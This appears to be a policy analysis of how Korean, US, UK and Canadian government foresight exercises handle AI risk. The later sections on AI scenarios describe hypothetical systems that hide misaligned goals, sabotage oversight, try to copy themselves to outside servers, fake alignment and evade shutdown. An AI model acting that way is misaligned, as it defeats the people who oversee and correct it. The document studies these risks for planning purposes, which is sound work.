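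Ahn's comparison also shows how much the detail of a list matters. In 2017 the Korean forecast included technologies for predicting earthquakes and giving early warning. By 2022 it had information technology for earthquakes and compound disasters, public data platforms, and robots that respond to disasters in buildings and cities. Japan's 2019 survey had about three times as many future technologies, including a way to predict earthquakes caused by injecting material underground. As Ahn describes it, this topic deals with an unintended consequence of engineering and is listed alongside natural hazards. A comparable AI topic would be a method for predicting when a model used by thousands of companies will fail in all of them at once. However, people who study earthquakes already expect disasters, so panels on computing may not think of such a topic as readily.

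### AI among the megatrends to 2050

KISTEP's seventh forecast is under way and looks ahead to 2050. Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously* previewed a forum on 21 May 2026 at which Shin Dongpyeong, the head of KISTEP's foresight centre, was to present the first year's results. He had five megatrends:

1. Social change and more diverse values
2. AI, digital transformation and technological innovation
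3. Demographic change and a shrinking society
4. The climate crisis and sustainability
5. Uncertainty in the global order

This list describes climate as a crisis and AI as an innovation. The organisers were less positive about AI in the forum's theme, an "era of multiple crises", where they counted the AI transition among the things happening at once. Neither description identifies a particular danger from AI. An AI megatrend could lead to a list of useful products or a list of safeguards, and the panels choose between them when they move from trends to technologies.

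The other speakers' subjects are more informative. Park Byungwon, of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, was to propose ways of dealing with "polarization and declining trust resulting from technological advancement", which are clearly unintended consequences. Bae Soonmin, who co-chairs an AI forum run by an association of scientists and engineers, had a strategy for a human-centred AI transition. Yoon Junghyun, of the Institute for National Security Strategy, was to speak on national, economic and technological security, which could include misuse. But these were the speakers' own proposals for national strategy. KISTEP would still have to turn them into questions for its experts before anyone estimated a date for the loss of trust or rated it.

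### Alignment as a weak signal

Alignment does appear by name in a smaller Korean exercise. The Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) publishes a yearly outlook on digital technologies, and the edition for 2026 lists "distributed AI alignment" (SPRi, 2025), which presumably means keeping many AI systems that work together in line with what people want.

SPRi's researchers took 100 candidate technologies from reports by the European Union, the World Economic Forum, the UN Development Programme, the consultancy Gartner and other large institutions. They then ran a Delphi survey in two parts, a preliminary one with specialists in futures research and a main one with technical experts. The experts considered how new each technology was, how much influence it would have and whether anyone could build it. Thirty remained, 16 of them new since the previous year. SPRi sorts these 16 by the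 strength of the signal:

| Signal | New technologies in the outlook for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weak | Quantum internet, distributed AI alignment, quantum sensing |
| Emerging | Quantum AI, large action models, general-purpose AI robots, zero-trust architecture, neuromorphic computing, language models as operating systems, communication between AIs, tactile holography, AI-based radio access networks |
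| Trend | Agentic AI, AI chips, AI-based chip design, chips for running trained models |

Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, is already a trend, and communication between AIs is emerging. Aligning such systems is still a weak signal, in the same group as the quantum internet. Together, the three entries show that the systems are more established than one of their safeguards. The separate ratings in Japan's survey reveal less. A weak signal is a technology that is not yet well established, so the label doesn't mean that the experts thought alignment unimportant.

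The selection method probably works against safeguards. An unsolved safety problem rates poorly on feasibility, however badly people need a solution. Because the candidates came from other institutions' reports, a Korean expert would have had little chance of adding a concern that those institutions had not noticed.

### Planning for AGI and for 2045

The science ministry has set up two exercises of its own. One is a council of 17 outside experts that looks for issues the government should prepare for between 2030 and 2035. 머니투데이 (Money Today) reported on the council's first meeting, held on 13 May 2026, in *제미나이·챗GPT 많이 쓰는데 내 삶은 왜 그대로일까?* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the members that the AI company Anthropic expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, within one or two years, and its rival DeepMind by 2030. He asked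 them to assume that AI would then build AI, and that superintelligence would follow. On that assumption, he wondered whether the government's roadmap, which includes 260,000 graphics processors by 2030 and additional data centres, was still suitable.

The minister deserves credit for being willing to reopen a plan because the dates had changed, which is what foresight is supposed to make officials do. But if AI systems are going to build their successors, the country also needs to know who will check the successors and who can stop the process, and more processors don't help with either. The minister asked about the direction of policy as well as its pace, so the council can take up these questions.

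The first meeting dealt mostly with unintended consequences. Kim Juho, a computer scientist at the university KAIST who serves on a UN panel on AI, argued that once AI agents take part in society, technology and institutions must be designed together for everyone to benefit. He wanted people to learn to use AI so that no group is left behind. Kwon Han-seul, a film director who works with AI, was less worried about jobs. If two people can make a film that used to need 20, he said, the 20 will make ten films. That would keep all 20 employed only if audiences paid for ten times as many films, and any other trade in which AI multiplies output would need a similar rise in demand.

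One advantage of the council over a survey is that it can refer problems to other bodies. The ministry plans to have research institutes study the main issues in depth, and to take those that concern several ministries to a meeting of the ministers involved.

The second exercise is a strategy for 2045, the centenary of Korea's liberation from Japanese rule. In June 2026 the ministry appointed a general committee and eight subcommittees to write it. According to 머니투데이's *광복 100주년, 진정한 '대한민국 기술주권' 준비 착수* (2026), they are to use backcasting, describing an ideal Korea in 2045 and then identifying the scientific problems the country must solve to get there. One subcommittee covers "superintelligence and hyperconnectivity". Heads of government-funded research institutes run six of the eight. They know what Korean laboratories can do, but their institutes could receive much of any resulting funding,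 so they have reasons to favour new research challenges over limits on research.

Bae, who co-chairs the general committee, said at the launch, "I think agentic AI is the liberation of humanity," according to 머니투데이's *2045년, 예상 못한 기술 뜬다…지금 준비해야* (2026). He expects AI to take over productive work and leave people time for other work and for each other, and he asked whether it still made sense to debate population decline. A labour shortage is a real problem for Korea, and machines may well relieve it. But Bae takes for granted that people whose work is automated will still have an income, and that the agents will do what their owners want.

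The youngest adviser, Park Su-bin, a 27-year-old physicist, offered a better guide to the next 20 years. She suggested looking back at how people in 2006 had prepared for 2026, because a field that nobody notices now could be dominant by 2045. She was arguing for basic research, but her point applies equally to risks. Around 2006, for example, AI had almost vanished from Japan's surveys.

To gather concerns from outside the committees, the ministry planned a public survey, open until 21 August 2026, on people's hopes and concerns about new technology. 아이뉴스24 (iNews24), in *AI '환각' 줄이는 핵심 기술 개발 外* (2026), reports that the ministry intends to use the answers both for its picture of 2045 and for choosing technologies. Respondents can therefore raise a concern, such as an AI that nobody can switch off, without proposing a technology to address it. The ministry plans to publish an interim strategy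 by the end of 2026 and the final one in April 2027, so it is too early to judge how it will treat these concerns.

### Who studies the harm

In 1999, after conflicts between ministries, the Korean government separated KISTEP from the Science and Technology Policy Institute. Liang links this separation to the start of a system for assessing how technology affects society. A 2001 framework act widened KISTEP's role to cover both national technology forecasts and technology impact assessments. The two tasks are separate in law, but because one institute does both, forecasters may be able to learn about potential harms by asking their colleagues.

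It is not yet established what the statutory assessments found about AI, or whether KISTEP's forecasters used those findings. Outside the statutory system, SPRi is a useful comparison because its researchers have produced both a technology outlook and a study of AI risks.

The risk study, *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석* (2024) by Noh, Yoo and colleagues (노재원, 유재흥), covers types of risk and actual cases, including malicious use and malfunction. Noh and colleagues conclude that such risks are already causing real damage and that countermeasures have become urgent. They add that more powerful models are likely to bring unintended results, systems that people can't control, and harm to society.

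The following table sets the study beside the other recent Korean work.

| Work | Looks ahead to | Method | Treatment of AI | Risks or concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISTEP's seventh forecast, first year | 2050 | Megatrends first | One of five megatrends | Polarisation and loss of trust, as a speaker's subject at the forum |
| SPRi's outlook for 2026 | Short, medium and long term | Delphi survey, 30 technologies from 100 candidates | Agentic AI is a trend | Alignment, as a weak signal |
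| Ministry's council | 2030–2035 | Quarterly meetings of experts | AGI dates and computing capacity | People left behind by AI |
| Strategy for 2045 | 2045 | Backcasting | Subcommittee on superintelligence | Open until publication; public survey on concerns |
| Noh and colleagues | No set year | Review of risks and cases | Current and frontier models | Misuse, malfunction, unintended consequences, loss of control |

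Studying risks separately from the technology forecast made them easier to name. Noh and colleagues didn't have to fit risks such as loss of control into questions about how competitive Korea was in a technology and when the country would achieve it. They also wrote with some independence. The science ministry's promotion fund paid for the study, but according to a notice at the front, the contents are the researchers' personal views and may differ from the ministry's official position.

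The same notice makes it easy for an official to accept a forecast that feeds into the national research plan but dismiss the risk study as the opinion of four researchers. SPRi's own outlook a year later did include a form of alignment, but the idea may have come from abroad rather than from the study, because the candidates for the outlook came from the reports of large institutions, several of them international.

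One could test the link at KISTEP by following a single technology through both the assessment and the forecast. Suppose the assessors found that AI hiring tools were rejecting qualified older applicants. If the next forecast included a method for auditing such tools, or asked experts whether one would be ready before most employers used the tools, the assessment would have influenced the forecast. If the forecast only gave the tools a new tipping point, keeping the two procedures separate would have protected the study of the harm, but the study would not have influenced the forecast.

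## AI risk in intelligence and defence trend reports

Intelligence agencies and defence ministries also commission foresight, but they use it to learn how the world could become more dangerous for their country rather than to choose research priorities. Unlike Japan's survey panels, their analysts can therefore explicitly label a development as a danger.

The best-known American series is *Global Trends*, by the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government. Its British counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, whose seventh edition (2024) looks ahead to 2055. NATO also publishes a science and technology outlook to 2045, but the comparison below covers only the American and British reports.

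### How analysts write the reports

The US National Intelligence Council has published its Global Trends report every four years since 1997, at the start of each presidential term, to give the administration a framework while it writes its national security strategy, according to the council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*. The council relies heavily on outsiders. Its *GT 2040 Acknowledgements* thanks three contractors for running simulations, scenario exercises and workshops, and more than a dozen organisations for research, including RAND, the Brookings Institution and the National Science Foundation.

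The British team did more of the work itself. Its members divided the world into nine regions and five "shared spaces", such as the oceans and cyberspace, and a small group researched each one. They held workshops, visited or called 40 countries, drew on 47 academic institutions and produced more than 60 research papers. They say they consulted over 10,000 people. From this work they identified six drivers of change, including competition between powers, ageing populations and climate change, and 22 trends under them. Two of the trends directly concern AI. One is that societies will become more automated and dependent on AI, and the other is that companies and states will compete harder for a technological edge.

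The analysts then built four scenarios on a grid with two axes. One runs from powerful states to power spread among many actors, and the other from cooperation to competition. They used these scenarios to write five longer pathways to 2055, including a Chinese-led order, a major war followed by deglobalisation, and a world where companies and cities take over from failing states.

None of the five pathway descriptions mentions AI. The threats in the one titled "Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation" are climate change, organised crime, weapons of mass effect (the ministry's term for nuclear weapons and others that do damage on that scale), a new pandemic and the disruption of satellites. The scheme's axes are about who holds power and how they get along, so AI matters mainly as something that makes one actor stronger than another, and an AI system that escapes everybody's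 control doesn't fit at either end of either axis.

### Runaway AI in *Global Trends 2040*

The council published its seventh edition in April 2021, and AI was prominent enough to make headlines, including Bloomberg's *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From Digital Currency to AI* (2021). Much of what the council wrote about technology concerned rivalry. Security Management's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* quotes its forecast that "state and nonstate rivals will vie for leadership and dominance in science and technology". The council closely linked this race to the contest between the United States and China, and warned of "cascading risks" to the economy, the military and society.

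The same concern with rivalry shapes the most hopeful of its five scenarios, in which open democracies revive under American leadership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Democracy 2040* (2021) describes the revival as beginning with innovation in open societies, which brings economic growth. In this scenario, technology is the reason democracies prevail. The council also considered unintended effects, and expected AI, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing to eliminate some jobs and disrupt supply chains.

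*Global Trends 2040* does mention loss of control, which it calls "runaway AI". In a short passage on existential threats, those that could damage life on a global scale, the council lists it with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning "anthropogenic", or man-made. It adds that technology can help reduce such risks as well as create them, and that surviving them takes resilient strategies.

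This is a partial success when judged by the four questions for reading an exercise. The council named the risk in 2021, well before most governments discussed it in public. It also gave a rough rating by describing the dangers on the list as low-probability. But "low" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a hundred thousand, and a single label doesn't help readers distinguish between four such different dangers. The world already had thousands of nuclear weapons, for example, while nobody had built a runaway AI.

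The passage has no remedy specific to AI, and the council couldn't have made anyone responsible for one. As Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* explains, the rules forbid American intelligence agencies from recommending policy, and with good reason, because analysts who campaign for a policy may start to slant the evidence. Separating analysis from policy works for a familiar danger such as a rival's missiles, because the Pentagon knows it is responsible for dealing with them. For runaway AI, it was much less clear in 2021 which department should act on the passage.

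The next edition of *Global Trends*, which comes out every four years, was due in 2025. That August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to which the council belongs, announced that it was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that produces the series, as part of a wider reorganisation. It accused the group of pursuing a political agenda and said the draft of the new edition broke professional standards of analysis. Outsiders can't judge that charge without the draft. Unless another office takes over the work, the series' last published view of runaway AI will be from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

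### AI in Britain's outlook to 2055

The British report runs to 456 pages, and its section on AI takes up about three and a half of them, with boxes and a photograph. The chapter on Antarctica has 16. AI also comes up in many other places, so the page count understates the attention it gets, but it does show how little room the team had to explain the technology. This is how the chapters on technology and on conflict, with the closing pages on an alternative future, deal with the main risks:

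| Risk | What the analysts expect | How likely they think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and disinformation | People already use AI to spread false stories and influence elections | Under way, and a "growing concern" |
| Biological weapons | AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology make them easier to develop | "Could" make their use more likely |
| Cyberattack | Damage "of existential proportions", above all if AI widens what attackers can do | "Could" happen |
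| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces use more automated and autonomous systems | "Likely" by 2055 |
| Job losses | Intelligent machines replace workers and widen inequality | "May" happen |
| Unrestricted competition to develop AI | New risks with global consequences | "Could" happen |
| Loss of control | Not described | None given |

The entry on biological weapons is the most careful. It can help planners decide whom to watch because the analysts distinguish crude weapons, which might interest terrorist groups, from sophisticated ones, which they expect to remain available only to the most capable actors.

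The conflict chapter also uses the word "existential", but to describe a cyberattack, which a person would have to launch. The analysts come closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on AI that writes or develops its own code, which they call "not an implausible development" in the longer term. Safety researchers worry about this because people could find it hard to check or stop a system that keeps rewriting itself. The analysts first suggest that it could revolutionise computer games. They then discuss interactive virtual worlds, space holidays in virtual reality and software that reads people's thoughts, and they expect the ethical questions to lead to pressure for regulation.

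The omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance, since the British government had hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where loss of control was discussed, less than a year before the report came out. The report took years to research and may have been too far along to change much. Its closing pages do say that finding ways to collaborate on the safe development of AI could become more pressing, and present this as a chance to build trust between powers. The suggestion is sensible, but it is two sentences long and doesn't explain what "safe" would involve.

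The analysts also put no numbers on any AI danger, although they do for some others. They cite projections that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by mid-century, and that climate change will cause or contribute to 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Those figures come from health bodies with decades of data. Nobody has comparable data on AI, so a precise figure would not have been justified. But a rough range, or a ranking of the AI risks against each other, would have been more useful to a planner than a list of things that could happen.

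The team plotted its trends on a chart of uncertainty against impact on global security instead of assigning probabilities, and described the ratings as subjective. The trends are broad. Growing dependence on AI, for example, could go badly through unemployment, sabotage or system failure, and its position on the chart doesn't show which of these worried the people who rated it.

### When the failure is on one's own side

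Analysts who study threats usually start with an actor, such as a rival state or a criminal gang, and ask what it wants and what a new technology would let it do. This method suits the misuse of AI. A forged video of a prime minister, for example, has a forger, a target and a motive, and an intelligence agency can look for all three. But the method may miss accidents, such as a navy's own software mistaking an airliner for a missile, because no enemy is involved.

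A paragraph in the British technology chapter headed "Manipulation of artificial intelligence" begins with failings in how algorithms learn, including cases where they have misidentified people in legal proceedings. Its emphasis soon shifts to people who might encourage such biases for malicious purposes. Both problems are real, but they need different remedies. Better testing would catch many of the unintentional errors, while countering sabotage requires guarding the training data and finding the saboteur.

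The British report gives some attention to ordinary failures. It explains, for instance, that software for sorting Covid patients by their chest X-rays rated people scanned lying down as more seriously ill, because the most serious cases in its training data had been too sick to stand. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program that had learned a bias against women from ten years of hiring decisions. Both are good examples of unintended harm, and the report proposes explainable AI as part of the solution.

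But the examples come from a hospital and an online retailer. In the chapter on conflict, where the equivalent failure could kill people or start a war, the analysts mostly treat autonomy as a purchasing decision. They argue that countries with shrinking populations may have little choice but to automate, and that governments will weigh the relative price of machines and soldiers, public tolerance of casualties, and legal and ethical objections. They also expect success or failure in combat to affect how quickly states invest. The chapter doesn't discuss who would be harmed by a failure, or how an opponent would respond to an attack that no commander had ordered.

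The analysts' warning that biased algorithms could undermine trust in the intelligence that commanders receive is a partial exception, because it concerns a failure of one's own equipment that can happen without enemy interference. Rawsthorne, who heads strategic foresight at the ministry, makes a similar point in *The democratisation of intelligence*. He writes that the spread of information and AI tools brings new risks of "fragmentation, trust, and control" along with faster decisions. He seems to mean control of information among allies more than control of the AI itself.

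The UK Ministry of Defence may also have studied how its own AI systems could fail in papers it did not publish. It planned a series of follow-up papers on what the trends imply for defence, and said that some would probably be classified. A government has obvious reasons not to publish how its own weapons could go wrong. The public report still matters, because the ministry recommended it as evidence for its Strategic Defence Review and also wrote it for allies and other departments. Officials without access to the classified papers will have learned much more from it about what enemies might do with AI than about how Britain's own systems could fail.

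This imbalance is not inevitable in security work. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a set of scenarios about AI itself, lists loss of control to a "rogue superintelligence" alongside attacks by malicious actors.

### A survey of AI failure from inside the intelligence world

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts to rate AI misuse and failure side by side. All three were researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. Bailey's contact address is at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but they state that the views are their own and not the government's. Kilian later wrote *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*.

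The paper first divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how fast capabilities grow, who develops the systems and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. Speed, for example, ranges from a slow transition to a "fast takeoff", an abrupt jump in capability. The paper counts 47 conditions, although its table of results lists 46. The method's attraction is the number of possible futures it covers. Taking one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544, compared with four from a grid with two axes.

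Experts then rated each condition separately for its likelihood and for its impact on security and stability. The researchers recruited them from universities, AI companies, groups that study existential risk, and defence and intelligence, and also through online forums on alignment. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, because many experts found the impact questions too speculative. These are the average ratings for the main risks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

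| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is the dominant risk | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| System failure is the dominant risk | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural harm is the dominant risk | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Goal misalignment: the AI gets its objective wrong or pursues it harmfully | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Inner misalignment: the AI learns a different objective that training doesn't reveal | 0.56 | 0.57 |
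| Influence-seeking: the AI gathers power or resources to reach its goal | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The experts thought failure was more likely than misuse to be the main problem, and about as damaging. The British report put more emphasis on misuse, and the results probably differ because of who answered the survey. People who post on alignment forums have usually already decided that alignment is hard, while police officers who deal with fraud might well have put misuse first. The survey therefore can't establish which risk is greater, but it shows that people close to the intelligence agencies could ask about failure and get usable answers.

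Influence-seeking had the highest impact rating of the risks in the table. Kilian and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Nobody told the agents to collect objects, but they learned to hoard them and build shelters because this helped them win. The researchers then imagine an AI that manages electricity for two towns and diverts power from a third to do its job better. They also describe a military case missing from the British conflict chapter, an autonomous weapon that performs well in every test but fails in use. The experts rated this kind of hidden flaw, called inner misalignment, lowest of the three technical risks, perhaps because it is the hardest to picture.

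The ratings are not probabilities, although they sometimes appear as percentages in the paper. Only one risk can be dominant, so the probabilities of misuse, failure and structural harm should add up to at most 1, but the ratings add up to 1.97. A score of 0.74 means the experts leaned toward "likely", not that they saw a 74% chance.

This causes trouble in the next step, where the researchers combined conditions into scenarios by averaging their scores. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race to build it 0.55, so the pair received

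(0.51 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.53

If the scores were probabilities, the pair's score would be impossibly high. Two conditions can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so the score could be at most 0.51, and if the conditions were independent it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. Averaging makes detailed scenarios look about as likely as their parts, when every added detail should make them less likely. The method is still useful for sorting conditions into groups, which is how the researchers used it. An algorithm clustered 1,120 pairs with similar scores, and they wrote four scenarios from the clusters.

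The most dangerous scenario is "Emergence", in which AI makes a sudden leap within 20 years and seeks power for itself. The researchers set it in a non-Western state because their clustering grouped high-impact conditions together, and the experts rated the impact of advanced AI at 0.66 if it came from the Asia-Pacific region but only 0.20 if it came from the United States or Europe. The experts still thought the United States or Europe by far the most likely place for advanced AI to appear (a likelihood of 0.78, against 0.54 for the Asia-Pacific).

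An expert worried about a shift in military power could defend that gap, at least from a Western point of view. The gap makes much less sense for misalignment, since an AI that pursues the wrong goal is no safer if its developers are American. The scenario places the leap in a rival's laboratory, which makes misalignment look like a foreign threat even though it could also happen at home.

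## Government scenarios written about AI itself

Some governments have also commissioned scenarios about AI alone. These scenarios have room to describe how an AI system might deceive its operators or escape their control, and they don't have to present the system as a future product or an enemy's weapon.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced the fullest government scenarios about AI. It drafted the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 and updated it in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, discussed five scenarios at a workshop in 2025. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures also began with scenarios, but its best-known result is a list of risks and policies.

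### How GO-Science built its scenarios

GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios quickly to inform the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, but the government didn't publish them until April 2025. They are an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper by the science ministry (DSIT) that doesn't represent government policy. The scenarios concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for the scenarios and a companion paper on risks.

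The team first chose its critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but are very hard to predict. There were five:

1. Capability: what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve
2. Ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems and who can use them
3. Safety: whether developers can build systems that work reliably and behave in line with society's values
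4. Level and distribution of use: how much people and businesses use AI, and how misuse affects them
5. Geopolitics: whether countries cooperate or come into conflict

Alignment therefore had a place in the exercise before anyone had begun to write about a particular future.

The team then defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. They used a technique called morphological analysis, comparing the outcomes in pairs and removing combinations that were implausible or incoherent. There are 40 pairs to compare, leaving out opposite outcomes of the same uncertainty. Each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so if the team had ruled out very weak AI in very wide use, for example, that single judgement would have removed a quarter of the possible futures.

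Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought were most diverse and most informative for officials, rather than most likely. They could therefore choose a future that most of them didn't expect.

Finally, the team wrote a story for each combination. They left out anything the UK government might do in response, because officials can't see what difference a policy makes if the scenario already includes it. They also left out any mostly benign future, since most of the experts thought governments would have to act to control the risks.

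### The five futures of 2023

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties:

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

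In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and both misuse and accidents do serious harm. Misuse is the main problem in the "Wild West", where authoritarian states and many others run their own systems, too many for the authorities to keep up with. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the systems do what their owners want, but automation has the unintended consequence of disrupting people's jobs, and the public turns against it. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors look for something else.

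Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge is the scenario closest to loss of control. Very general systems have spread quickly through the economy, and one of them may be so capable that nobody can test it for every use. GO-Science still gave this world a safety score of 4. The system might only appear to deserve that score, and the people in the scenario would struggle to find out. GO-Science noted in its companion paper on risks that there were no universally agreed measures of an AI system's dangerous characteristics.

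Safety scores 4 or 5 in all three scenarios with restricted access, but only 1 or 2 in both scenarios with open access. An official who tested a plan against all five would never encounter a world in which a few companies tightly control AI systems that are plainly unsafe. Linking safety to restricted access makes some sense, because people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but keeping a model private doesn't make it any easier to give it the right goals.

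### What changed in the 2026 edition

GO-Science wrote the new edition with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, and published it on 15 June 2026. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Justice. The outside reviewers and advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and several academics who work on AI risk.

The team kept the method and most of the uncertainties but made job losses a sixth uncertainty. They also renamed safety "security" and divided it into alignment, control, malicious use and interpretability, which is how well people can understand a system's reasoning. These are the scores that accompany the stories:

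| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale is relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than today's. In both of the slowest scenarios, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030. The scores therefore cannot be compared with those of 2023, when a 1 meant AI that had improved only somewhat since the start of the decade.

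In Slow Burn, AI agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, and attackers can hijack them. Defenders mostly keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, though hostile states use agents to talk to voters online before elections. These are failures of control, but people can usually contain them.

Open Frontier is more worrying, although its AI is no more capable. Free or cheap open models are almost as good as the best private ones, and criminals and states use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of a system because it is misaligned, because somebody has sabotaged it, or because one agent's failure spreads to others. The rogue systems then coordinate large numbers of copies, accumulate resources and evade shutdown. The scenario is especially useful for planning because it shows that loss of control could do serious damage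 without superhuman AI.

Augmented Growth was the only scenario with entirely new themes, and GO-Science added it to balance the set. In the scenario, dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make real progress on safety, and allied countries have agreed on standards for the most capable systems. They still can't easily tell whether other countries are following the rules.

In Transformation Economy, AI systems also generally do what their operators intend, but people override them less and less. People approve the big strategic decisions while agents carry out whole projects, so people gradually lose influence over decisions without any system resisting human control.

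Take-Off contains the clearest account of misalignment. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task. During training, the leading system has picked up goals of resisting control and gaining influence without its developers noticing. It hides those goals and quietly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. The United States is in an arms race with China, so officials dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical infrastructure. People still approve its recommendations, though they can't fully understand them. GO-Science adds that in the most extreme case, such a system could threaten human existence in the years up to 2040.

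This story explains why ordinary checks might fail, which is more useful to an official than simply saying that loss of control is possible. A regulator who relied on incident reports would see a series of solved problems, and waiting for proof of bad intentions would take too long, because by then nobody could verify the system's reasoning.

The security score is less helpful than the stories because it combines misuse with misalignment and loss of control. Open Frontier's score of 2 covers both AI systems that nobody is directing and criminals who use AI. Police can arrest the criminals, but stopping a rogue system may mean cutting off its access to computers. A department that used only the chart of scores wouldn't know which problem to prepare for.

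### How officials test a policy

GO-Science recommends backcasting, stress-testing a policy against all five scenarios, and considering shocks, such as the failure of a policy that officials had relied on. In one example, governments and AI companies have agreed on checks that every system must pass, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence across all its applications.

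As a hypothetical stress test, suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order its medicines, with a pharmacist approving every order. In Slow Burn the plan works, because agents still make odd mistakes and pharmacists are used to catching them. In Augmented Growth it works until the system breaks down and the staff find they have forgotten how to order medicines themselves. In Open Frontier the pharmacist can refuse a strange order but can't help when a rogue system takes the supplier offline. In Transformation Economy the agent is nearly always right, so the pharmacist approves hundreds of orders without reading them. In Take-Off the agent may conceal what it is doing, so the pharmacist's approval offers very little protection.

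The hospital could keep the approval step, but it would also want a second supplier and regular practice in ordering by hand. To prepare for Take-Off, it would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the pharmacist's judgement, such as a cap on order sizes enforced by a separate, much simpler program.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and used three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also redefined security as whether governance can manage risk without making the UK less competitive. This is a sensible question for a health ministry, but the definition no longer mentions alignment or control. The department also left out Open Frontier, the scenario in which rogue systems cause service outages at a fairly modest level of capability. Take-Off still includes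 a deceptive AI, but an official might easily conclude that the health service needs to worry about loss of control only if AI becomes superhuman.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what more advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The Privy Council Office hosted the event with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI researchers Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota wrote it up in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

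Participants received a background paper in advance, so they discussed scenarios that were already in draft. The paper combines three uncertainties. AI progress can stall, plateau, continue fast, accelerate or become exponential. People can either control the systems or not. The leading developers can be many, two or one. This makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota developed five scenarios for 2030:

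| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable and very widely used | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Short of human level in a few abilities, and mostly controllable | Accidents in critical systems; people gradually lose their say |
| Hypercompetition | Several controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Tyranny |
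| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds people in most or all mental abilities. The authors chose mostly extreme futures because they thought governments had neglected such futures. In two of them, people control an ASI. The authors said this was highly unlikely on a short timescale, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

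In the scenario about a rogue superintelligence, cautious companies lose the race to reckless ones that cut corners. The winning system pretends to be aligned and helps people with new technologies until it no longer needs them. Participants compared its arrival with colonisation and ecological collapse. They also considered extreme countermeasures, such as destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this could cause mass starvation. That risk is a strong argument for preventing a rogue superintelligence from emerging.

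National loyalties affected the discussion of a single controllable superintelligence. Participants who imagined it under Chinese control saw no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. The group that considered American control discussed benefits but also feared a nuclear first strike by a rival. It matters who controls such an AI, but one participant noticed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people held the technology, which would be a reason to worry about any single owner.

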